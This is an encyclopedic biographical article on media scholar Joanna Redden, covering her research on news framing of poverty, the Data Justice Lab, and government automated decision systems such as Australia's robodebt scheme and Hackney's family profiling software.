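# Joanna Redden: from research on news and poverty to data justice and government use of AI

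## Studies in Toronto and London, and research on how the news covers poverty

Joanna Redden is a Canadian media scholar who studies how governments use data and artificial intelligence, and what happens to people when those systems go wrong. She is a professor at Western University in London, Ontario, and a co-founder of the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University in Wales. In 2026 she won a Dorothy Killam Fellowship, which pays $80,000 a year for two years and goes to five to eight scholars annually, according to Western University's *Joanna Redden awarded Dorothy Killam Fellowship for AI research* (2026).

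Redden's later work often uses the terms "datafication" and "automated decision system" (ADS). Datafication means turning everyday activities into data that organisations can collect, analyse and use to inform decisions. An ADS is a technical system that helps or replaces human decision makers. Some use machine learning, but a simple scoring formula can also count. Her early research instead examined how newspapers write about poor people and what politicians do as a result.

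Before taking up that subject, she had worked as a print reporter and as a researcher for a television documentary series and a Canadian political party. She took a master's degree in communication and culture at Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University). She also held a fellowship at its Infoscape Centre for the Study of Social Media and a later one at the Goldsmiths Leverhulme Media Research Centre in London, according to Western University's *FIMS pleased to welcome two new faculty members*. ICTlogy's bibliography page *Redden, Joanna* lists "Blogs I Read" (2009), an article on partisanship and party loyalty among Canadian political bloggers that she wrote with six co-authors. They included Greg Elmer and Ganaele Langlois, with whom she later edited a book.

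Her doctorate in media and communications is from Goldsmiths, University of London. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *The Mediation of Poverty* (Redden, 2011), she names Natalie Fenton as her supervisor and the Leverhulme centre as her funder, and thanks a friend, Lina Dencik, who later worked with her at the Data Justice Lab. The Goldsmiths repository dates the thesis to 19 July 2010, but she must have finished it later, because she was still interviewing journalists in July 2011 and signed the declaration of authorship on 30 September that year. She was then an assistant professor at the University of Calgary before moving to Cardiff, according to Western University's *Joanna Redden*.

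### Two countries, four events

Redden's thesis began in 2007 with the question of why poverty persisted and inequality was rising in Canada and Britain after decades of growing wealth. She assumed that how a society defines poverty largely determines what it does about it, and that rival definitions compete in the news. She chose the two countries because they have similar welfare states, parliaments and public broadcasters, but their governments had approached child poverty differently. Tony Blair had committed the British government in 1999 to eradicating child poverty by 2020. Canada's House of Commons had voted unanimously in 1989 to end child poverty, but the federal government had no strategy for doing so. Redden wanted to know whether official targets changed the debate about poverty.

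To capture both the "deserving" and the "undeserving" poor, she looked at coverage of children and of immigrants. She built the sample around four events of 2008:

- the annual report card of Campaign 2000, a Canadian coalition against child poverty (21 November)
- a London march by the Campaign to End Child Poverty (4 October)
- new Canadian rules to fast-track skilled immigrants (28 November)
- the start of Britain's points-based immigration system (29 February)

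For each event she collected articles from the two weeks before and after. The Canadian outlets were the *Globe and Mail*, *National Post*, *Toronto Star*, *Toronto Sun* and the CBC's news site. The British outlets were *The Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail*, the *Sun* and the BBC's site. That gave her 1,573 articles. She added 183 from the 1960s and 1970s and 56 from alternative news sites, for a total of 1,812. She also interviewed 47 journalists, politicians, civil servants, researchers and activists.

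The total overstates the amount of independent evidence because she sampled both print and online editions, and newspapers mostly reposted their print stories online, so many articles appear twice. This duplication also showed that the web's unlimited space had not led to fuller coverage of poverty, except at the *Guardian*, the *Star* and the two broadcasters.

### How the coding worked

Frame analysis is a method that codes news stories by how they define a problem, its causes and its remedies. Two stories can be equally accurate and still frame poverty differently, because each writer picks out some facts and leaves others aside. Redden read about half the material before fixing her categories, then put the same yes-or-no questions to every article. For poverty stories there were four main ones:

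- Rationalization: does the story present poverty as a quantity, or as a matter of costs and benefits?
- Individualization: does it hold individuals responsible for causing their poverty or for getting out of it?
- Social justice: does it present poverty as a matter of rights or equality?
- Reform: does it suggest that poor people should change themselves, through training or counselling for example?

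One article could get a yes on several questions. She also recorded whether an article portrayed people as deserving or undeserving, and whether it depicted them as an "underclass".

A 143-word *National Post* story on the Campaign 2000 report card shows how the method works. According to the story, almost one child in nine, or 760,000 children, lives in poverty. The figure for First Nations communities is one in four, and the overall rate of 11.3 percent has hardly changed since 1989. The story also gives the income threshold for a two-person family and ends with the campaign's targets of a 25 percent cut in five years and a 50 percent cut in ten. Redden treats it as a clear case of rationalization. Nobody in the story blames the poor or mentions rights, so the answers to her other questions, as worded, would be no.

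Redden cared more about what the *Post* left out. The campaign's report opened with statistics to attract reporters, then spent most of its pages on causes. Its Ontario edition reported that 45 percent of the province's children in low-income families had a parent who worked full-time all year, and it linked higher poverty among some groups to discrimination. No news story in her sample mentioned this link. Her reading of the *Post* is slightly harsh, though, since the story does report the demand for a national strategy.

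A second coder checked 354 articles, about a fifth of the total, without seeing the original answers, and the two sets agreed 94 percent of the time. Because two people answering yes or no will often agree by chance, Redden also reported Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For rationalization, 91 percent agreement gave a kappa of 0.81, and the other frames scored between 0.81 and 0.85, which is good by the usual standards. These scores are probably a little high, because partway through, the second coder went back over the disagreements and could change answers. The second coder also started after the main coding was complete and found the rationalizing and social justice frames confusing.

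### What the counts show

These are Redden's percentages for 2008. The column on individual responsibility covers poverty stories only; the other two include immigration.

| Outlet | Articles | Rationalizing | Individual responsibility | Social justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Globe and Mail* | 129 | 47% | 54% | 11% |
| *Toronto Star* | 270 | 37% | 18% | 23% |
| *National Post* | 66 | 50% | 59% | 14% |
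| *Toronto Sun* | 57 | 30% | 41% | 14% |
| CBC News online | 29 | 52% | 9% | 21% |
| *The Times* | 212 | 80% | 30% | 9% |
| *Guardian* | 394 | 58% | 26% | 26% |
| *Daily Mail* | 226 | 78% | 40% | 1% |
| *Sun* | 87 | 72% | 30% | 1% |
| BBC News online | 103 | 84% | 17% | 15% |

Redden concluded that rationalizing and individualizing frames dominate the news in both countries. The British figures support this better than the Canadian ones. Her counts add up to rationalizing frames in 71 percent of British articles but only 41 percent of Canadian articles. About three in ten poverty stories in each country put responsibility on the individual, so "dominate" is a strong word for individualizing frames.

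Redden saw a rationalizing frame as a sign of neoliberalism, by which she meant the habit of judging everything, including people, by market criteria. But her coding question is broad enough to include nearly any story built on statistics. The BBC has the highest score in the table, yet she praised it for explaining the points system better than most of its rivals. She accepted that statistics are no problem in themselves and that campaigners use them well, but objected that reporters gave the numbers without causes or solutions. Her coding schedule had no question about social causes, so this objection rests on her close reading of particular stories.

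Canadian and British coverage differed most on immigration. Canadian papers mostly treated immigrants as a benefit to the economy, while British papers mostly treated them as a cost to control. Redden found underclass depictions of migrants in 67 percent of the *Sun*'s immigration articles and 61 percent of the *Daily Mail*'s, but in 8 percent or less at every Canadian outlet except the *Toronto Sun* (32 percent). She attributed the difference partly to electoral politics. About a fifth of Canada's population was foreign-born, compared with roughly 8 percent of Britain's, so Canadian politicians had more to lose. Coverage also depended on who was available to quote. When Olivia Chow, a New Democratic Party MP, said the Canadian rules would expose temporary workers to exploitation, two newspapers reported it. Activists had been making similar criticisms for months, but reporters quoted Chow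 by name.

### Alternative sites and older newspapers

Redden made two further comparisons to show what mainstream coverage lacked. She looked at four alternative news sites, Rabble.ca and Mostly Water in Canada and *Red Pepper* and IndyMedia in Britain, and found social justice frames in 45 of 56 articles. The contrast with mainstream coverage is huge, but partly to be expected, because these sites exist to make such arguments, as *Red Pepper*'s editor told her. The comparison is most useful as proof that different coverage of the same events was available, though hardly anyone was reading it. In 2011 Rabble.ca ranked 4,055th among sites visited by Canadians, while the CBC ranked 28th.

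She also studied how the *Globe and Mail*, the *Star*, *The Times* and the *Guardian* covered similar events between 1967 and 1975. Coverage from this period, the end of the post-war welfare expansion, was mostly similar to coverage in 2008, though she had expected it to be very different. Social justice frames were about as common in both periods at the *Globe* (12 percent in the earlier period, 11 percent in 2008) and the *Guardian* (29 and 26 percent), but fell from 31 to 23 percent at the *Star* and from 18 to 9 percent at *The Times*. Rationalizing and individualizing frames already appeared in the earlier coverage.

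She did find a change in what people meant by justice. In March 1975 the National Council of Welfare, a federal advisory body, reported that 24.5 percent of Canadian children were poor. A *Star* editorial responded by backing a guaranteed income and described eliminating poverty as hard but possible. By 2008, when the rate was about half that, the Ontario government was promising to cut child poverty by a quarter in five years. Her claim that the language of rights had faded is plausible, and the editorial is a good example, but the claim is her interpretation of a small number of articles, and the counts alone would not establish it.

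### Speed, and the people who make the news

Redden conducted interviews to find out why the news covered poverty as it did. Nearly everyone agreed that politicians respond to what is in the news. Cheri DiNovo, a member of Ontario's legislature, told Redden that "nothing changes without media coverage". Among the politicians, researchers and activists, only an organiser with the Ontario Coalition Against Poverty did not rely on the news to get political attention.

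Redden had not planned to focus on speed, but it became a theme of her research. A former *Daily Mail* reporter remembered having an hour to write a story there, and had since written some in half that time. A *National Post* reporter described coming back from a press scrum and writing 150 to 200 words for the website before starting on the newspaper version. Redden used accounts like these to explain how time pressure affects coverage of poverty. Websites need constant updates, so reporters have less time for research. They can quickly write up a new statistic from a trusted source or one family's story, but explaining wages, rents and benefits takes longer. Poverty also counts as old news, so a story about it needs a new number or a striking case to get published at all, and campaigners learn to supply both. Digital tools helped activists share information, but they also filled politicians'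 and journalists' days with messages, which left less time for anyone to question the usual way of talking about poverty.

This is a convincing account of how newsrooms felt to the people in them, but it does not fully explain the frames, which were already in the papers of the 1970s, decades before news websites. Redden therefore wrote of an intensification. She did not compare rushed stories with slow ones, which would have been a more direct test. The *Toronto Star* also fits this explanation poorly. It ran a long "War on Poverty" series under the same pressures from 2007 until dropping it in 2009, so editors evidently had some choice. Several interviewees credited the series with pushing Ontario towards its poverty strategy.

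The design has other gaps, most of which Redden acknowledged. She left out television and photographs, could not get interviews at *The Times* or the *Sun*, and reached few civil servants. She also did not study readers, so the thesis cannot show that these frames changed anyone's mind. She relied on earlier research, much of it American, for evidence of that effect. She suggested practical remedies, such as assigning reporters to poverty full-time, as several Canadian newspapers had done after 1968.

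Redden published some of this work as *Poverty in the news* (2012), a chapter in a collection on social media and democracy, and then as a book, *The Mediation of Poverty* (2014). The book is 181 pages, shorter than the thesis. In it, Redden moves the argument about speed earlier, directly after the frame analysis, and gives advocacy and activism their own chapter.

### From news to data

The thesis touched on what would become her next subject. In 2010 the Canadian government announced that it would replace the mandatory long-form census with a voluntary survey. Redden took up the writer Linda McQuaig's argument that this would make the poor easier to ignore, since they are less likely to answer voluntary surveys. In this case, the definition of poverty depended on what the state chose to count, even before journalists were involved.

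*Compromised Data* (2015), which she edited with Langlois and Elmer, was her first book on data itself. Its premise was that social media data are a compromised source of knowledge about society, because the companies that gather them do so for commercial ends and control who may study them. Researchers who rely on such data therefore have to examine how those data were produced. Redden's chapter, "Big data as system of knowledge", extended this question to government in Canada.

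## The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff and the idea of data justice

Redden was a lecturer in Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture. In 2017 she founded the Data Justice Lab there with her colleagues Lina Dencik and Arne Hintz, and the three became its co-directors. The lab dates its launch to 17 March that year. The speakers at the launch were Virginia Eubanks of the think tank New America, Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub and Steven Renderos of the Center for Media Justice, according to Cardiff University's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017).

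The lab built on work each of them had already done. Hintz had studied digital citizenship and surveillance, and Dencik had studied how British police used social media to watch for extremism and disorder. Redden had contributed to the Infoscape centre's research on social media and big data.

Emiliano Treré, a Cardiff lecturer who wrote about activists' use of media, joined later. He was a member of the lab in 2019 and a co-director by 2022. He had co-founded the Big Data from the South Initiative, and the lab's writing about data outside Europe and North America draws on his work.

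The four now work at different universities. Hintz is still at Cardiff, as a Reader, and the lab has hubs in Britain, Spain and Canada, according to Cardiff University's *Leading critical data and AI scholars gather in Cardiff* (2026). Dencik is a professor at Goldsmiths and leads its research on AI justice, according to Goldsmiths' *Lina Dencik*. Treré is a researcher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, according to CiTIUS's *Ao Sol Session XVI*, and Redden is at Western.

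### Beyond privacy

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about mass surveillance. Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Treré (2019) explain in *Exploring Data Justice* that the leaks were a turning point for the lab's founders. The article introduces papers from the lab's first conference, which brought over 200 people to Cardiff in May 2018.

The four thought that the debate about data had become too narrow. Supporters of new systems talked about efficiency and security, and critics talked about privacy and data protection. Neither side said much about who loses access to services or whose working conditions get worse. The four used the term "data justice" for an approach that studies datafication as a question of social justice and power, as well as privacy and technical accuracy. Dencik and Hintz had already used the term in a 2016 article on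 activists' resistance to surveillance, hoping it would interest a wider range of political movements.

### A fraud score, seen three ways

A benefits-fraud score illustrates the difference. Suppose a council receives 10,000 benefit claims in a year, 200 of them fraudulent. It buys software that scores each claim for risk, and staff delay payment on the highest-scoring claims while they check the documents. The figures are invented, but British councils have used such systems, called risk-based verification.

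Someone concerned with privacy would ask what information the council collects, whether it needs all of it and who else can see it. These questions are useful, but the council could answer them all well and still withhold money from the wrong people. Asking claimants for consent would not help much either, since they can hardly refuse if they need the money for rent.

Someone concerned with technical fairness would ask whether the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica ran a well-known test of this kind in 2016, comparing the risk scores of 7,000 criminal defendants with what the defendants went on to do. The scoring software was much more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants than white defendants as future criminals.

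Say that 2,000 of the council's honest claimants are disabled and 7,800 are not. The software wrongly flags 15 percent of the disabled claimants (300 people) and 5 percent of the others (390). Engineers could adjust the thresholds until both rates are 7 percent. The software would then pass this test of fairness, but it would still hold up payments to 686 honest people, compared with 690 before.

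Someone using data justice would first ask why the council is scoring claimants at all and who gains from it. The council might save staff time, and the supplier gets a contract and can keep its formula secret. The claimants lose some power because they cannot challenge a score if they do not know how the software produced it. In *Data justice*, a 2025 chapter for criminologists, Redden writes that governments have long sorted people into deserving and undeserving to justify refusing them help, and she argues that automation builds this sorting into code. She had earlier looked for the same distinction in newspapers.

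Two papers from the 2018 conference give examples. Sora Park and Justine Humphry studied the automated system that the Australian welfare agency Centrelink used to check benefits, and found a punitive policy built into its design. Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das interviewed people who relied on India's subsidised food programme after the government tied it to Aadhaar, a biometric database of the population. They identified new legal, informational and design-related injustices. In both cases, much of the problem would have remained even if the system had been more accurate.

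### The option of not using a system

Redden treats whether to use a system as an open question. She writes that people's competing values and political aims shape their views about "if and how" to deploy a technology. The council could therefore drop the score and hire more caseworkers without first proving that the software was biased. Several American cities made a similar choice when they banned facial recognition before their police forces had adopted it.

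A claimant who refuses to let the council score her may lose the benefit, so an individual right to opt out helps her little unless the council has to offer another way to apply. People who depend on a service usually need a collective decision about the system instead, which is why the lab became so interested in public participation.

The contrast with rights can be overstated, though. As Dencik (2025) points out in *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, campaign groups in the Netherlands went to court against SyRI, a data system used in welfare, and won on human rights grounds. The rights argument defeated the whole system rather than just correcting its error rates.

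### A critique or a goal?

The group has never been sure that a just data system is possible. In 2019 they wrote that "data justice" could seem like an oxymoron, given how much economic power now depends on collecting data. If so, treating it as a goal might only make unjust arrangements look respectable, and the term would be more useful for criticism. They also recognised that others wanted an ideal to guide their push for particular reforms.

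Redden's chapter condenses the introduction to *Data Justice* (2022), a book by all four, and leans towards the first view. She writes that data justice has no predefined end goal and no fixed practices that apply everywhere. This makes the approach flexible but hard to use as a basis for decisions. Two council officials could work through every question about the fraud score, agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to keep it.

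Linnet Taylor, a scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, has an account that is easier to apply. In 2017 she defined data justice in terms of how people are "made visible, represented and treated" through the data they produce, and she stressed autonomy, including the ability to opt out of data collection. Taylor and colleagues have since turned her framework into four benchmarks for governing AI, in *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (2025):

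- strengthening public infrastructure and public goods
- inclusiveness
- contestability and accountability
- global responsibility

The council's secret formula would probably fail on contestability, for example. In a response, *What role can governance play in data justice?*, Dencik (2025) calls the benchmarks ambitious and considered, but doubts that governance can achieve so much while powerful interests are consolidating around AI. The two accounts are compatible. Taylor's is more useful to an official who has to approve or reject a system, while the Cardiff group's better explains why the official was offered it.

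### Criticisms

In *The politics of data justice* (2025), Azadeh Akbari of the University of Twente criticises the field's reliance on participation. Data justice projects tend to propose giving people more of a say, but researchers have written little about what this could mean under an authoritarian government, where objecting may be dangerous. She also argues that these projects treat people as universal decision makers unaffected by datafication. A claimant who has spent years being scored and checked, for instance, may have learned to keep quiet. Akbari wants data justice to help people recover a humanity that data systems have taken from them, an idea she draws from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire.

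She had presented an earlier version at the lab's 2023 conference, in a session that Dencik chaired. The article then appeared in the same journal issue as the group's introduction, *Collectivity in Data Governance and Data Justice* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2025). In the introduction, the four ask what responses to datafication might look like if they did not start from the individual. This partly answers Akbari's point about universal decision makers, but it does not deal with authoritarian states.

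Another complaint is that the first wave of data justice research came mostly from Anglo-European universities, a point made in *Advancing data justice research and practice*, an interim report that the OECD posted in 2025. The Cardiff group had seen part of this problem in 2019, when they objected to a debate centred on the United States. Their first example of a different setting was Europe, but they also mentioned Asia, Africa and Latin America. The papers they introduced covered India, slum-mapping projects in several cities and Indigenous map-making.

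Dencik herself has made perhaps the most worrying criticism. She accepts that the relationship between data and justice is "far from settled", and she thinks companies and regulators have taken advantage of this by turning justice into things they can manage, such as individual data rights, ethics codes and the removal of bias from algorithms. Her main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. She reads the law as treating justice mostly as a matter of privacy and non-discrimination, and as encouraging paperwork and technical fixes while the market for AI keeps growing.

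Dencik's remedy is to give groups of people more control. She points to research on countries such as Germany and Sweden, where employees have a formal say in how their workplaces are run, through works councils or co-determination laws, and are better placed to deal with the data their employers collect. This is a good example because the institutions already exist. But benefit claimants have nothing like a works council. Dencik is also clearer about who should decide than about what they should do when their interests conflict.

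### How much influence the public has

The lab had already looked for ways to give the public a say. Between 2019 and 2021, with money from the Open Society Foundations, it studied how people in Britain could influence the data systems that public bodies use. Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, reported the results. Redden was one of six authors. The project looked at six routes:

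- consultation by public bodies
- citizens' juries and similar events
- oversight and advisory bodies
- campaigns and legal action by civil society groups
- alternative ideas about who should own and run data systems
- teaching people how data systems work

Most councils had not consulted the public about risk-based verification, and there was near-consensus that they did not need to. The researchers called this "disappointing and inadequate", because the algorithms were privately owned and their accuracy was in doubt. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police did slightly better with facial recognition. They told the public what they were doing, but did not let people's views meaningfully shape policy. Scotland was more cautious, and had a biometrics commissioner whose job appeared to include public engagement.

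Citizens' juries were more promising. Organisers bring together a cross-section of the public, who discuss an issue and make recommendations. In 2019, a jury in Manchester considered AI in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. The next year, 100 people met in London to discuss the use of health and care data, and a Citizens' Biometrics Council examined facial recognition. The team concluded that people without technical training could understand these subjects well enough to make detailed policy proposals, so officials can no longer use complexity as an excuse for leaving the public out.

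In 1970, the political theorist Carole Pateman distinguished three kinds of participation. In pseudo participation, people take part but have no power. In partial participation, they can influence a decision, and in full participation, everyone has equal power over the outcome. Hintz and colleagues used her distinction in a 2023 journal introduction based on the project. By this standard, the juries reached partial participation at best, since none gave participants the power to decide.

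Public consultations often had the most direct effect when the question was narrow, but a narrow question also gave the organisers more control. A jury asked how the police should use facial recognition may never discuss whether they should use it at all. The researchers warned of "participation-washing", where an institution consults people mainly to make its decision look legitimate. Random selection causes another problem, because a panel that represents the whole population may include very few of the people a system affects most.

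The other routes had limits too. Oversight bodies often lacked enforcement powers and relied on guidance. Civil society groups won improvements, but mostly after the harm was done. Digital rights groups worked separately from groups campaigning on welfare or migration. Learning about data systems did not necessarily lead people to act, but teaching materials worked better when a particular community made or used them for its own purposes.

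The project's 64 interviews were with people from government, oversight bodies, civil society groups and technical projects. Benefit claimants were not a separate group among them, which is a gap in a study of how affected people can be heard. The findings are therefore stronger on what institutions offer the public than on what claimants would want from them. One of the more practical ideas in the report is to involve communities in procurement, while a council can still decide not to buy the system.

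## Studies of government data systems, their harms and their cancellation, 2017 to 2022

Much of Redden's research between 2017 and 2022 investigated which government data systems existed and what damage they had done. She and her colleagues needed to know this before they could discuss how the public might influence those systems.

### Recording harms

A data harm is damage that people or groups suffer because of how an organisation collects, shares or uses data about them. Redden, Brand and Terzieva (2020) logged such harms online in the *Data Harm Record*, using examples from published work. In *Six ways (and counting) that big data systems are harming society*, Redden explained that they did this because the risks of big data were getting too little political and public attention. She sorted the cases into six kinds of harm, including discrimination and data breaches.

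The record is good evidence that a particular harm can happen, but not of how often it does. If a welfare office wrongly cuts someone's benefit and she never tells a reporter or a lawyer, the record will not include her case.

Redden (2018) used some of these cases in *The Harm That Data Do*, an essay for *Scientific American*. She explained that some harms come from mistakes, which may mostly affect one group. Other harms come from data that may be accurate. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers, offered lists of rape victims and people with dementia, which would be more dangerous if they were more accurate.

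One of her examples came from Arkansas, where nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm that set the hours based on a questionnaire, which nurses helped people fill in. Seven people sued, six of whom had lost more than 30 percent of their weekly care. Their lawyer used a court order to get information about the algorithm and found many problems. In May 2018 a judge told the department to stop using it. The department refused, and the judge found it in contempt.

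Redden concluded that people who want to challenge a government data system usually need to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to do it alone. She also wanted governments to publish maps of where and how they were introducing these systems.

### Finding the systems in Britain

Britain had no such map, so the lab tried to make one. In *Data Scores as Governance* (2018), Dencik, Hintz, Redden and lab researcher Harry Warne studied "citizen scoring" across British public services. *The ‘golden view’* (2019), a journal article from the same project, defines citizen scoring as the use of data analytics in government to categorise people, assess them or predict what they will do.

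The team started with government documents and news reports, then sent Freedom of Information requests, which public bodies in Britain must answer by law. A request can produce a contract or a policy document, but researchers have to know what to ask for, and officials can withhold commercially sensitive details. The team therefore also held workshops and interviewed public sector workers and civil society groups. The interviews helped the team learn what staff did with a score.

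The project identified 53 councils that used these systems, and a report by the campaign group Liberty added 14 police forces. The project also included six detailed case studies. The team found no systematic information about where public bodies used these systems and no common practice among councils, according to Privacy International's *Data scoring in UK councils lacks consistency or oversight*. Some councils built their own software, while others bought it from companies such as Experian and Xantura. Councils also varied widely in how much they would disclose, so the count of 53 is probably too low.

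Redden, Dencik and Warne looked more closely at data systems in child welfare in a 2020 article for *Policy Studies*, covering their politics and economics as well as the technology. Money was an important factor, because central government funding for English councils had fallen by nearly a third in real terms since 2010, and a system meant to find troubled families early was also expected to save money.

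### A search for cancelled systems

By 2020 governments in several countries were abandoning automated decision systems they had tried or planned. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand, Ina Sander and Warne investigated why, with support from the foundation Carnegie UK.

The primary research ran from February to September 2020. The team asked researchers and civil society groups for examples of paused or cancelled systems, and searched news stories, government documents and websites by keyword. They covered Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe, partly because they could read the languages used there. They then chose 12 systems for case studies, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

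The search produced 61 cases, 33 of them in North America. More than half (32) were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare and benefits. The definition was loose enough to include an algorithm that planned school bus routes in Boston and a health records project in the Australian state of Victoria. The cases ended at different stages:

- 3 in development
- 9 after a pilot
- 31 after governments had put the system to use
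- 18 through a ban or moratorium in advance

The team also recorded the reasons for each cancellation. Most systems had more than one, so the figures add up to 147.

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
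| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common reason for cancellation, in about half the cases, was that officials doubted the system worked. This finding is useful to campaigners, since an official who is unmoved by arguments about justice may still care about wasting money.

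### How far the numbers go

Redden and colleagues were encouraged that about half of the cancellations came before full use. They saw this as a sign of a "politics of care", in which governments take time to consult people and investigate a system before adopting it. But 18 of those 30 cases were advance bans, many of them on facial recognition, and a city can ban a technology without testing it. Excluding the bans, governments stopped 31 of the remaining 43 systems (72 percent) only after putting them to use. The team also warned that police in places with bans might already have tried facial recognition through outside companies such as Clearview AI, so some of the bans may not have been early.

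Legal action was also less common than the table suggests. Nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action were city ordinances, which councillors passed after years of campaigning. The other ten were legal challenges, about one in six of all the cancellations. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in the tenth the government dropped the system before a court reviewed it.

The figures for media and civil society may be skewed because the team found its cases partly by searching the news and asking civil society groups. This made it more likely to find systems that journalists or these groups had criticised, and it could easily have missed a council that quietly let a contract lapse. The researchers also admitted that it was hard to tell whether press coverage had caused a decision or only come before it.

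The study also cannot provide a failure rate. It covers 61 cancellations, but nobody knows how many systems governments have tried because most governments do not publish lists of them.

The case studies are more detailed, but the interviewees were mostly critics of the systems. For the Australian case, the team interviewed a legal aid manager and a Green senator. For the Dutch fraud system SyRI, it interviewed three people who had worked on the case against it, while two Dutch officials declined to be interviewed. In Illinois, where the child welfare department had dropped a system for predicting which children were at risk, the team approached four people and interviewed none. As a result, the study explains how opponents fought a system better than it explains why officials wanted it or what changed their minds.

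### Robodebt

The Australian agency Centrelink had long compared claimants' reported income with tax office records. When the two did not match, staff investigated. Under a scheme that became known as robodebt, the government automated this process and changed how it calculated debts.

People on benefits reported their income every fortnight. The tax office had totals for longer periods, so the system spread each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, as the judge Jonathan Beach (2026) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Redden's essay and the 2022 study describe this step in reverse, as if Centrelink had used fortnightly pay to estimate a year's income. Her main point, that averaging hurt people with irregular work, still holds.

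Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She reports everything correctly. The tax office has an annual total of A$26,000, which the system turns into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If an income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit to A$50, the system finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. She gets a bill for A$5,850 and owes nothing. (The figures are made up, but the method is the real one.)

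People then had to prove the system wrong. They had 21 days to correct a discrepancy, and some needed payslips from up to seven years earlier. Many never saw the letter, because Centrelink had sent it to an old address or an online account they no longer checked, and first heard of the debt from a collector. If someone did not explain the discrepancy, the department treated the debt as real and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Because staff no longer checked each case, the number of notices rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

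The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered money from about 381,000 of them.

People who had received notices set up a campaign called Not My Debt, where they published their stories and shared advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate inquiry criticised the scheme in 2017, but it continued for more than two years. It ended after Victoria Legal Aid took up the case of Deanna Amato, who had a debt of about A$2,500. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful because it relied on averaging, and around the same time it stopped raising debts from averaging alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

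Joel Townsend of Victoria Legal Aid told the researchers that "the failure was upstream of the technology". Later evidence strongly supports him. Beach quotes a royal commission (a public inquiry), which found in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted in 2014 whether averaging was lawful. Officials then told ministers that the law would need to change, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. Automation then let the government make this mistake on a huge scale.

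### Compensation since the study

Redden and colleagues put the value of the robodebt class action at A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and about A$112 million was compensation. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the settlement, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

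On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first, and called robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". Of the new settlement, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, and robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

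Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who lost money to an unlawful debt. It is A$1,000 for people who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they paid, if they can show that the debt claim harmed them. An individual assessment takes longer but can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a robodebt contributed to the death.

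Fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual ones from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore wait until 13 years after the scheme began, which supports Redden's argument that the courts are a slow remedy. The government is also exempting the money from tax and benefit income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

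### Hackney's Early Help Profiling System

The system in Hackney, a London borough, ended much more quietly. In 2015 the council began working with Xantura on software to predict which families would need extra support from social workers. The software combined school attendance and results, health records, housing and economic information into a risk score for each family. When a score passed a threshold, social workers received an alert and a report. After two years of testing, the council began using the software to produce a monthly list of 10 to 20 families, though social workers still decided what to do about them.

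The council did not tell families that it was using their data this way. Xantura argued that the system would work less well if people knew, and said it could not share details for commercial reasons. Local Liberal Democrats objected on privacy grounds, and the *Hackney Citizen*, a local newspaper, covered the story critically.

The council dropped the system in 2019. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the council had "not been able to realise the expected benefits". The data were more limited than it had expected and varied in quality, and the software did not fit well with the council's other systems. This seems inconsistent with a report the year before that alerts had led to early support for 400 families. Both could be true if social workers would have found most of those families anyway, but the public record does not show whether they would have, or how many families the system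 flagged wrongly.

Hackney also shows that the study's stages can be hard to tell apart. The council called the project a pilot, but by the end social workers were receiving monthly lists of real families, so for those families it was hardly different from full use.

### What the researchers recommended

Redden and colleagues made ten recommendations, aimed mainly at Britain. They wanted all levels of government to contribute to public registers of their systems and keep the registers up to date. They also wanted more money for regulators and other oversight bodies, whose work had already brought results. Clearview AI, for example, stopped offering facial recognition in Canada after privacy commissioners investigated it. Another recommendation was that governments assess a system's impact on equality before introducing it. These assessments would consider how several systems might affect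 the same person, since someone who depends on many public services is more likely to be harmed by an error.

Another proposal would require anyone introducing a system to explain publicly how similar ones had failed and what would be different this time. This is sensible and would cost little. A council buying fraud software, for example, would have to address robodebt and a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

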